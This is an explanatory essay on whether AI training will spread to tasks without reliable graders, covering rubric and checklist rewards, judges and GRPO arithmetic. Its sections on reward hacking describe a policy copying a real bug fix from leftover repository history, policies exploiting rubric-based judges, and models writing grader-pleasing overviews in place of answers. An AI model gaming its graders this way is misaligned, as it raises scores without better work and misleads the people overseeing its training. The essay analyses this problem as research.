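# Will the range of tasks AI can be trained on keep widening, or stall where graders become unreliable?

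## What makes a task trainable, and what is being forecast

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind a high score more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, turned to it in earnest with OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that supply them with practice tasks, report that the laboratories have since widened the range of tasks. By early 2026, office work such as filing expense reports or building a pivot table was one of the main areas of growth.

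Training a model on a task requires a way to score its attempts. A program can check a numerical answer against a key, but not whether a legal opinion is sound or a short story is good. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), programs cannot verify the great majority of real-world tasks. Researchers have begun using other language models to score these tasks, but they disagree about how widely this will work.

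### The training loop

The model in training is the *policy*. Whatever scores its attempts is a *grader*: a test suite, an answer key, a program, or another language model, which then goes by the name of *judge*. In one round of training the policy receives a task, such as repairing a bug, and makes many separate attempts at it. The attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The grader gives each attempt a score, R. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline, b, often the average score on that task, and what remains is the attempt's advantage:

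A = R − b

The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) fits REINFORCE, GRPO and other algorithms into this scheme.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the bug and two of them pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and why one would discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. The supply of tasks at the right difficulty is therefore a separate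 limit from grading.

The grader's score is the only measure of quality that training uses. If the grader gives bad work a high score, training reinforces that kind of work as efficiently as it would reinforce good work.

### Verifier's law and Karpathy's conditions

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this dependence on the score into a general claim. He began with the observation that checking some tasks is far easier than doing them. A sudoku takes many trials to solve and almost no time to check. Other tasks run the opposite way: fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a novel diet in a sentence, though testing it on a population would take years. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task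 that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

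Wei expected AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years". His evidence is the history of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Most have been easy to verify, and AI has so far solved them. This is decent evidence for the half of the law about checkable tasks, but poor evidence about other tasks. As Wei notes, a test without agreed answers and quick, reliable checking would struggle to become popular, so few benchmarks cover hard-to-verify tasks.

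Wei's point that verifiability is not fixed is more useful for a forecast. People can prepare a task beforehand so that it is easier to check. With an answer key, checking a competition problem takes only a simple comparison, and with thorough test cases, nobody has to read the code. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. For example, a list of famous Dutch footballers helps in checking an answer to "name a Dutch soccer player" but will miss the obscure ones. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei extends the claim to physical problems, such as finding the best catalyst for a reaction, provided that people build ways to measure the results quickly and at scale. The preparation costs money (Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one training task between $200 and $2,000), and much of the disagreement about the next few years is about how much it can do to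 make tasks verifiable.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view as a practitioner in his November 2025 post *Verifiability*. He asked to what extent an AI can "practice" a task, and set three conditions on the environment. It has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same place; efficient, so that many attempts can be made; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt. Where a task fails these conditions, he expected progress to depend on imitating human examples or on *transfer* (improvement that spills over from other training), which he described as "fingers crossed". He listed creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag.

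By April 2026, Karpathy (2026) had added in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that a model's strengths also depend on what laboratories choose to train it on, and that commercial value influences that choice. A model can stay weak at a task that can be checked reliably because no laboratory chose to train for that task.

### A coding problem, a memo and a novel

The two lists are easier to judge on actual work, such as a coding problem that comes with tests, a novel, and a diligence memo, which falls between the other two. Analysts write a diligence memo for the prospective buyer of a company. It sets out what the company owns and owes, which contracts could cause trouble and whether the price makes sense.

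| | Coding problem with tests | Diligence memo | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, as far as the tests reach | For the facts; less so for the weight of each risk | No, good readers disagree |
| Fast | Seconds | Hours for an expert, minutes for a judge | Days for a reader, minutes for a judge |
| Scalable | Yes | Only with judges | Only with judges |
| Low noise | Mostly | Depends on the judge and its sources | Doubtful |
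| Continuous reward | Share of tests passed | Share of key facts and risks found | Rough rankings |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes, with a frozen set of files | Yes |
| Efficient | Yes | Slow and costly attempts | Slow and costly attempts |
| Rewardable | Yes | In part | Only through a judge's opinion |

Even in coding, grading is less reliable than it looks. A researcher at a young lab told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some make better engineering trade-offs, and the tests give them all the same score.

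Some parts of the memo are easier to grade than others. Each figure has a source somewhere in the company's files, so a grader with a list of the figures can check them. Whether the memo gave enough weight to the right risk is a matter of judgment, and whether the purchase was wise may not be clear for years, as with the diet. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests models on long expert assignments in eleven fields, and its finance example is very close to this case. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the model works inside a mock private equity deal, in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and has to find the facts in some 2,000 files.

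Training AI to write novels is hard because readers disagree about which novels are good. Speed and scale are not really obstacles, since an AI judge can read a novel in minutes and thousands of judges can read at once. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people irreducibly disagree about the right answer, no verifier that always returns the same yes or no for the same answer can be perfectly accurate. If seven readers in ten accept a chapter and three reject it, a fixed verdict matches at most 70% of them. The same limit applies to human editors. The proof leaves open whether training can work with a grader limited in this way, because a judge that predicted the majority's taste would still provide some signal.

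### From exact checks to unaided judges

Graders differ in how much of the judging someone has done before the grader sees an attempt. With an *exact check*, someone has done nearly all of it. The grader compares a number with the answer key, runs a test suite, or, in one of Brown's examples, compares the final state of a database with the expected state. A task that can be graded this way is a *verifiable task*.

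A check can be exact in how it reaches its verdict and still be wrong. *SCALECUA* (2026), a paper on training models to operate computers, used Python programs to inspect and score the result of each task. Expert reviewers examined 160 attempts and agreed with the programs on 82.5% of them. Roughly one verdict in six was therefore at least open to dispute, even though most people would consider these tasks automatically verifiable. Agreement was 78% on the general desktop tasks, which implies 90% on the scientific software tasks that made up the rest.

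A *scaffolded check* is a grader supplied in advance with a reference answer, a list of key facts, tools, or a program that inspects the end state. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes judges that receive the question, a reference answer and the last step of the response, and return either a yes-or-no verdict or a graded score. The judge still has to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing, but that is much easier than working out the answer.

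A *rubric-guided judge* grades work against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task, rather than against an answer fixed in advance. For the memo, the rubric might include "states the company's net debt correctly" and "flags the supply contract that lapses on a change of owner". The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula combines the marks into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mainly claims that training tolerates a fair amount of grading error, but it also notes that training on open-ended work this way depends strongly on the quality of the verifier. The kind of error matters a lot, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many attempts, while a judge that always favours the same feature can teach the policy to produce that feature.

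At the far end stands the *unaided judge*, a language model that reads the response and says how good it is.

Real systems mix these. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) observes that existing judges often only read the response, and presents one that also uses a rubric and tools. This judge scores a response by the number of hard rules it satisfies, and breaks ties with graded marks on softer principles. A grader's place on the scale depends on the help it has, so the same judge model moves towards the exact end when it has a reference answer.

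### Reward hacking

A policy might be trained to fix a bug in a code repository, starting from the version before the real fix. If the task's builders carelessly leave the repository's later history on the machine, the policy can look up the real fix and copy it. The copied fix passes the tests and earns full marks, so training makes the policy more likely to look up fixes without improving its debugging.

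*Reward hacking* is raising the *training score*, the score a policy is trained to increase, without improving the work it is meant to measure, or even while making that work worse. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because the policy makes many attempts, some happen to use a shortcut, and the training update reinforces whatever scored well. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task.

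Builders can hunt for such holes when a program does the checking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running an agent on the developer's training tasks and discarding every task it hacked. Holes are harder to find when grading relies on judgment, because nobody has a list of the ways an essay can score well without being good. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained a policy against a rubric-guided judge and had three strong judges from different model families assess the results (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Using stronger judges in training reduced the exploitation but didn't end it. When the rubric left out important failings, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The judges without the rubric were also language models, so the experiment doesn't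 establish which model people would prefer, but it does show that a model's score can rise without the model getting better.

### Stating the question so that it has an answer

A forecast about which tasks AI can be trained on therefore cannot rest on training scores. Here a task counts as *trainable* if training against a grader produces gains that independent experts also find. Independent means that the experts did not write the rubric and that they compare work from before and after training without knowing which is which. The comparison should use fresh tasks of the same kind. (Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei discusses, searches for the best solution to one particular problem. That can be very valuable, but it does not show that a model has become better at a kind of work.)

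Experts also disagree with each other. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis criticized GDPval, an older OpenAI test of professional work, partly because human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of it. So a confirmed gain has to mean a clear majority over many comparisons.

The question is how many kinds of work without such expert-confirmed gains by late 2026 will have them by the end of 2028. It helps to distinguish three answers.

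- Continued widening: new kinds of work keep joining throughout the period, including kinds that no exact check covers.
- A stall in some fields only: some open-ended work joins, while in other fields serious attempts raise training scores and experts see no improvement. Memos might join and novels not.
- A general stall: almost no open-ended work joins, and gains stay within verifiable tasks and their near neighbours.

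On the *widening view*, graders will keep opening new kinds of work to training, while on the *stall view* they will stop doing so once they are no longer reliable enough. A partial stall is the easiest result to claim after the fact, since some field will do badly in nearly any outcome, so a forecaster has to name the fields in advance. A field in which nobody made a serious attempt is evidence for neither view. Some failures also have causes other than the grader. If the training score climbs but experts see no improvement, the grader is probably at fault. If the score never climbs, the cause may well be something else, such as too few successful attempts. Transfer complicates the picture too, because training on code might improve a model's memos. That would matter a great deal to analysts, but it would not make memos trainable.

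In late 2026, hard tests are running out for tasks whose results can be checked. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME 2025 and the coding test LiveCodeBench as legacy evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation organisation METR write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

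Progress on open-ended work has been less even. On GDPx the best model scores 12%, and Under30CEO reports that nearly every model scores zero in finance and law, though eight-hour assignments over thousands of files test stamina and searching as much as judgment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmark trends imply. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing output that an AI grader would rate highly. That is one commentator's impression, but it is roughly what we would expect if training stalls where graders become unreliable.

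## How rubrics and checklists become training rewards

A diligence memo has no answer key, and a judge that grades it as a whole must settle many questions at once. A rubric splits that judgment into smaller questions, most of which a weaker judge can answer. Training still needs a single number for each attempt, so the marks must be combined, and the way they are combined affects what the policy learns.

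### From criteria to a reward

Each prompt in the training set comes with its own rubric. For the memo, it might have four entries:

- states the company's net debt correctly (weight 5)
- flags the supply contract that lapses on a change of owner (weight 3)
- compares the price with recent sales of similar companies (weight 2)
- gives a figure that the company's files contradict (weight −4)

The last entry describes a fault, so its weight is negative. The judge receives the prompt, the attempt and one criterion, and returns 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud and colleagues combine these marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

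R = [ Σ⁺ wₖgₖ + Σ⁻ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k and gₖ is the judge's mark for it. The first sum covers the criteria with positive weights and the second covers the faults, so an attempt earns points both for what it includes and for the faults it avoids. The denominator is the sum of the weights' absolute values, in this case 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. A memo that meets the first two criteria and avoids the fault scores (5 + 3 + 4)/14 = 12/14, or 0.86. If the same memo contained a contradicted figure, it would lose the 4 points and score 8/14, or 0.57.

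Most of this work trains with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Its baseline is the average score of a group of attempts at one prompt, often 8 or 16, and it then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four memos:

| Memo | Criteria met | Contradicted figure | Reward | Advantage |
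|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Net debt, supply contract | No | 12/14 | +1.60 |
| B | Net debt, supply contract | Yes | 8/14 | −0.53 |
| C | Net debt | No | 9/14 | 0 |
| D | Supply contract | No | 7/14 | −1.07 |

Training makes memo A more likely and memos B and D less likely. Without the contradicted figure, B would have done as well as A. But a memo's advantage also depends on the other memos in its group. If the other three had scored 7/14, 6/14 and 3/14, B would have been the best of the four, with an advantage of +1.07, and training would have made it more likely despite the contradicted figure.

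A single grading error can also make training reinforce a response it would otherwise have discouraged. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give credit for generic statements when a criterion requires specific content. If the judge counts a remark in B that the price reflects the market as a comparison with similar sales, B's reward rises to 10/14. Its advantage goes from −0.53 to +0.28, while C's falls from 0 to −0.28 even though C is unchanged.

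Some teams use a slightly different formula. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, subtract the points for faults and divide by the positive points alone, which gives memos A and B 8/10 and 4/10. This widens the gap between the memos but leaves the advantages unchanged, because the new rewards are only the earlier ones shifted and stretched, and GRPO removes both the shift and the stretch. The advantages can change in the version that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives as standard. It raises negative totals to zero, so a bad memo and a terrible one may get the same reward.

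Dividing by the spread has a bigger effect late in training, when the attempts have become similar. If three memos score 14/14 and the fourth leaves out only the comparison with similar sales, the least important item on the list, it gets an advantage of −1.73. That is a stronger push than any in the table.

An exact check can be treated as a rubric with one criterion that a program marks. Rubrics therefore extend the older method, and developers can use both together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone.

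### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an early and much-cited test of the method at Scale AI, which supplies training data, and reported it in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. Qwen made 16 attempts at each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, judged them. They tested the medical model on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science model on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with fixed answers.

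Gunjal and colleagues mainly compared their rubric-trained policies with one trained on the same judge's overall score from 1 to 10, given without a rubric. The best rubric-trained policy did up to 31% better on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. When they replaced the question-specific rubrics with the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and containing no errors, the policy did worse. They attributed this to the generic criteria missing what each question required.

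The gain on HealthBench was much larger than the gain on GPQA-Diamond, but it is less certain. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but GPT-4o-mini decided whether an answer met them, and it had also been the judge in training. Measured against the stronger judges of Mahmoud and colleagues, it gave undeserved credit on about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, so part of the HealthBench gain may be undeserved. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because its answers are fixed. Experts didn't compare answers from before and after training on either test, so the experiment doesn't show that medical advice is a trainable task in the sense used here.

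Rubrics also made some weak judges more useful. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it scored 27.9% and 25.3%. Rubrics made almost no difference with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge (25.0% against 24.9%), so the benefit didn't shrink steadily as the judges got larger.

### Adding up the criteria or scoring the whole

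The methods described so far use *explicit aggregation*, in which a formula combines separate marks into a reward. With *implicit aggregation*, the judge sees the whole rubric, including its importance labels, and weighs the criteria itself to give one overall score. For a prompt with eight attempts and a rubric of 30 criteria, explicit aggregation takes 240 verdicts if the judge marks the criteria one by one, while implicit aggregation takes eight.

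Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with implicit aggregation. For explicit aggregation, they weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoiding a common mistake at 0.9. They found these fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle.

One of their medical examples shows how a weighted sum can go wrong. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 units, but the safe starting dose is about 150. The rubric has seven criteria, and the safe dose is one of two marked essential. An answer that got the dose wrong but met the other six would still earn 4.3 of the 5.3 points, or 81% of the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this general problem, in which a policy makes up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

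Equal weights would make this worse. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that several minor criteria can then together outweigh an essential one, and that overlapping criteria credit the same thing more than once.

The clearest evidence on the choice comes from the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model. Its developers trained with each method for 200 steps and tested on two harder versions of HealthBench:

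| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |
| Share of positive criteria met in training | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Explicit aggregation did better on the plain scores but much worse once scoring accounted for length, because its answers had grown to about twice the length of the others. The developers chose implicit aggregation. They suggest that a judge giving one overall score stops raising it once meeting further criteria no longer changes its assessment, while a weighted sum keeps rising with each additional item met. The growth in length also fits the arithmetic above, in which minor criteria have more influence on training as attempts become alike. Rubrics also encourage longer answers because,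 as *Eat Your Precision* (2026) observes, they list many things an answer should contain and only a few that it must avoid.

With implicit aggregation, nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria, and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 leaves many attempts tied. Several teams have therefore kept the weighted sum and tried to fix it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an attempt fails any essential criterion, so the memo with the wrong net debt would earn nothing, whatever else it got right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria that must all be met and scores each group as one item.

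*MatrixReward* (2026) compares the attempts in a group instead of summing each attempt's marks. It finds the best and worst mark on each criterion and rewards an attempt for being close to the best and far from the worst. It also scales each criterion by how many attempts meet it, so a criterion met by one attempt in eight separates the group more than one met by four.

Careful weighting may matter less than these repairs assume, at least when the judge sees the whole rubric. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their criteria, the policy scored 38.8% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, against 37.2% with the labels. Removing the common mistakes from the rubric made no difference, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The first two results could mean that the judge weighs criteria sensibly on its own, or that the model that wrote the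 rubrics was poor at choosing weights and anticipating mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for the result on common mistakes. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes testing the weights directly by checking whether they rank the criteria in the same order as a panel of experts.

### Checklist feedback

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that best isolates the effect of the checklist. The researchers studied instruction following, using 130,000 instructions from real conversations between users and chatbots. Their checklists are made up of yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100.

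A large model can write a checklist directly from an instruction, but the checklists were better when it first read answers from four small models of different sizes and then listed the ways an answer could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, 90% of the items written this way tested a single thing, compared with 68% of those written directly from the instruction.

A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored each answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the team averaged the scores. When a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the team included the program's result in the average.

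Viswanathan and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO trains a policy to favour the better answer in a pair. The policy wrote two answers to each instruction, and they kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. The table compares the result with two alternatives on five tests. In one alternative, the same large judge scored answers without a checklist. In the other, the scores came from Skywork, a *reward model*, which is a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

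| Test | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork reward model | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Training with the same judge improved the policy on all five tests when the judge used the checklist, and on none when it didn't. This is good evidence that splitting up the question helps a judge, at least when the question is whether an answer did what the user asked. The table doesn't fully support the paper's title, because the reward model did better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, the two tests of general helpfulness. The checklist's smallest gain was on IFEval, which tests formatting rules that a program can check, and the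 team says small differences there are probably noise.

The judge scored two answers to a translation request, one a correct Spanish sentence and the other a jumble of fragments in several languages. Without a checklist, it gave both 100. With a checklist asking whether the text was Spanish and whether it translated the whole sentence, it gave the correct answer 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program attached to the checklist gave both answers 100, so it didn't help here.

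Reward hacking still appeared in early runs, where some policies learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer. In response, Viswanathan and colleagues added a requirement with the maximum weight to every checklist. It required the response to address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

Grading also took by far the most time, at 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end Nvidia chips, compared with about three hours for training. Cutting the scores per item from 25 to five reduced grading to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

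### Where the rubrics come from

The most direct way to get a rubric is to have an expert write it. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or about ten each. This detail seems useful, since *RubricRAG* (2026) found that the rubrics people wrote for a particular question separated good answers from bad ones better than their more general rubrics did. But expert time is expensive, and a training set needs far more prompts than a benchmark does.

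Gunjal and colleagues instead gave a model the question and a reference answer, and asked it for 7 to 20 criteria. The resulting *synthetic rubrics* averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum. To see how much quality this gave up, the team trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which they also had the physicians' rubrics, and tested them on another 1,000:

| What the judge had in training | HealthBench score |
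|---|---|
| Only the question and the attempt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A synthetic rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A synthetic rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |

The synthetic rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model that wrote them could see a reference answer. A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. So experts were still needed in this experiment, but to write or check one good answer instead of writing a list of criteria. This could make rubrics much cheaper in fields that already have large collections of good answers. It helps less where good answers are rare or confidential, as diligence memos usually are.

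Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, went further and built about 110,000 rubrics without any human writing them. Their prompts cover medicine, science, writing, chat and the following of instructions. The process has three stages:

1. A model writes criteria from the question and a sample response, following a set of principles. For example, each criterion should test one thing and be checkable from the text.
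2. Several models from different companies do the same, and another pass merges their lists, removing duplicates and settling conflicts.
3. A model compares two of the best responses and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about whether the code handles an edge case efficiently.

The third stage exists because a model learns nothing from a rubric that every attempt satisfies. A strong Qwen model with 235 billion parameters averaged about 0.6 on the finished rubrics, which leaves room for improvement.

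Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each version of their rubrics. The model scored 60.9 on HealthBench with rubrics that a single model wrote from a simple prompt, 63.8 after they added the principles and sample responses, 65.0 after merging, and 66.2 with the full process. In a separate comparison, they kept Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions but replaced the rubrics with their own, and the score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The quality of synthetic rubrics therefore depends heavily on how they are made, and Li and colleagues improved it without adding experts.

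Their best model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, a far larger system. This doesn't show that the small model is better at medicine, because HealthBench grades answers against lists of criteria and the model had just trained extensively on such lists. On GPQA-Diamond, where the answers are fixed, it scored 58.5 against 85.7 for GPT-5.

Li and colleagues also dropped penalties. A policy trained only on positive criteria scored 66.2 on HealthBench, compared with 63.2 for one also trained on faults. They attribute the gap to the judge, which was less accurate at recognising faults. This is awkward for anyone training a model on memos, because a contradicted figure or an invented contract may matter more than anything the memo gets right.

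Running the judge was the other main computational burden. The largest judge Li and colleagues tried was several times slower than the rest but produced almost the same result as a judge half its size (66.4 against 66.2), so they used the smaller one. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave 60.3.

The third source is a set of principles that apply to every prompt. They take almost no effort to write, but on their own they have worked poorly. Gunjal and colleagues found that four generic criteria did worse than specific rubrics. Viswanathan and colleagues tried rating every answer on four fixed qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, and this scored 80.0 on InFoBench, against 84.1 for their checklists. Principles have been more useful in a supporting role. Viswanathan and colleagues used one to stop one kind of reward hacking, and Li and colleagues used theirs to guide the models that wrote the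 rubrics.

### Showing the policy its rubric

A rubric can only reward what the policy sometimes does already. If a rubric asks for a mention of the supply contract and none of the policy's eight sample memos includes one, that criterion has no effect on training. Zhou and colleagues' method, RuscaRL, addresses this by letting the policy see part of the rubric while it writes.

Within a group of eight attempts, the first sees the whole rubric and the last sees none of it, with the others in equal steps between. The mixture keeps the attempts different from one another, which GRPO needs. The help also fades over the course of training. The share of the rubric on show is multiplied by

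1 / (1 + e^(α(t − t₀)))

where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. In the best setting, α was 125 and t₀ was 0.2, which makes the withdrawal abrupt. The policy has nearly all the help until about 15% of the way through, half at 20% and almost none by 25%. Throughout, the update treats each attempt as a response to the bare prompt. The policy thus learns to write without the rubric what it wrote while looking at it.

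RuscaRL raised the score of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 500 HealthBench prompts from 23.4 to 56.4, while ordinary rubric training raised it to 52.0. Keeping the rubric visible to the model throughout training raised it to only 36.8, presumably because the model came to depend on the rubric.

*RISE-RL* (2026) reran the method on writing and chat tasks and found that the reward collapsed when the rubric was removed, after about 100 of 500 steps. The reward recovered gradually but never returned to its early level. That early level was inflated because the policy could see the criteria while writing, so the collapse doesn't mean that the method failed.

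Most of RuscaRL's advantage also disappeared when the policy first trained on answers from GPT-4.1, a stronger model. The policy then scored 56.9 with RuscaRL and 55.5 with ordinary rubric training. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B without the earlier instruction training, RuscaRL scored slightly lower than ordinary rubric training, at 35.4 against 36.5. Showing the rubric mainly helps a policy that rarely produces a good attempt, and training on good examples can provide much the same benefit.

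Zhou and colleagues also tested their models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions with fixed answers. For the version without instruction training, ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score from 8.5 to 42.0 but lowered the MedQA score from 55.3 to 48.2. RuscaRL raised the MedQA score to 58.2. For the version that already followed instructions, ordinary rubric training more than doubled the HealthBench score but changed the MedQA score by only half a point. Some of the HealthBench gain must come from learning how to present an answer, which can be useful to a patient, but ordinary rubric training did not teach the models much medicine.

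## The case that trainable tasks keep widening

People who expect training to spread to ever more kinds of work base this on a claim about graders. They think that graders improve for the same reasons that models do, so work that nobody can grade well today will become gradable later. The argument is scattered over essays, papers and interviews. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Judging is often easier than doing. Wei made this point in July 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, add that people can find the mistakes in a proof without having a correct proof to compare it with.
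2. Developers build judges from the same models they are improving, so each generation brings better judges. The team that built *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics with any off-the-shelf model, claims that its performance "can be instantly improved whenever better LLMs are released".
3. Help prepared in advance makes a hard task easier to grade. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, show a rubric to the grader but not to the policy, which makes checking a research plan easier than writing one.
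4. Models can write the rubrics, so the supply grows with computing power. Li and colleagues produced about 110,000 this way.

The conclusion is that new fields keep becoming trainable.

### What the conclusion needs

To train AI in a new field, developers need a grader that can tell better attempts from worse ones. They can get one if judging the work is easier than doing it, or if they can prepare enough help for the grader to make it easier. A field stays closed to training only if neither condition holds.

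The range of trainable tasks can keep widening only if judges keep improving. A fixed judge might make a few more fields trainable, but the model being trained would eventually produce work whose faults that judge couldn't detect, and tasks too hard for the judge to grade at the start would stay untrainable.

Having models write the rubrics only makes the process faster and cheaper, since experts could write them instead, as physicians did for HealthBench. The evidence that models can write good rubrics is also mixed. Gunjal and colleagues call expert guidance "crucial" for synthetic rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares rubrics on a test called RubricBench, where an open model scored 83.1 as a judge with human-written rubrics and 59.0 with its own. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, reached only 60.3 with its own rubrics. A better method of building rubrics helped far more than using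 GPT-5.4, bringing the open model within 0.3 points of its score with human rubrics, although the human rubrics were still better on rare, high-stakes matters such as when to refuse a request.

The argument also holds only if rising scores still reflect better work after the policy has trained against the judge for a long time.

### Who holds the view

In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why he thought human-level AI might be one year away rather than ten. Amodei put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He was very confident about verifiable tasks and expected AI to do coding from end to end in one or two years. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars,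 making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was still "almost certain we have a reliable path to get there" for these tasks.

Patel objected that stressing verification suggests doubt that the models can generalize. Amodei replied, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He compared reinforcement learning with the early GPT models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow set of texts, much of it fan fiction, and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to generalize. He thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks.

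This argument is about transfer, and Amodei gave no measurements for it in that exchange. Transfer does not make a task trainable in the sense used here, so Amodei could be right about what models will do by 2035 even if graders stop improving. Transfer might also help the graders, since judging a memo is a task that a model could get better at by training on other things.

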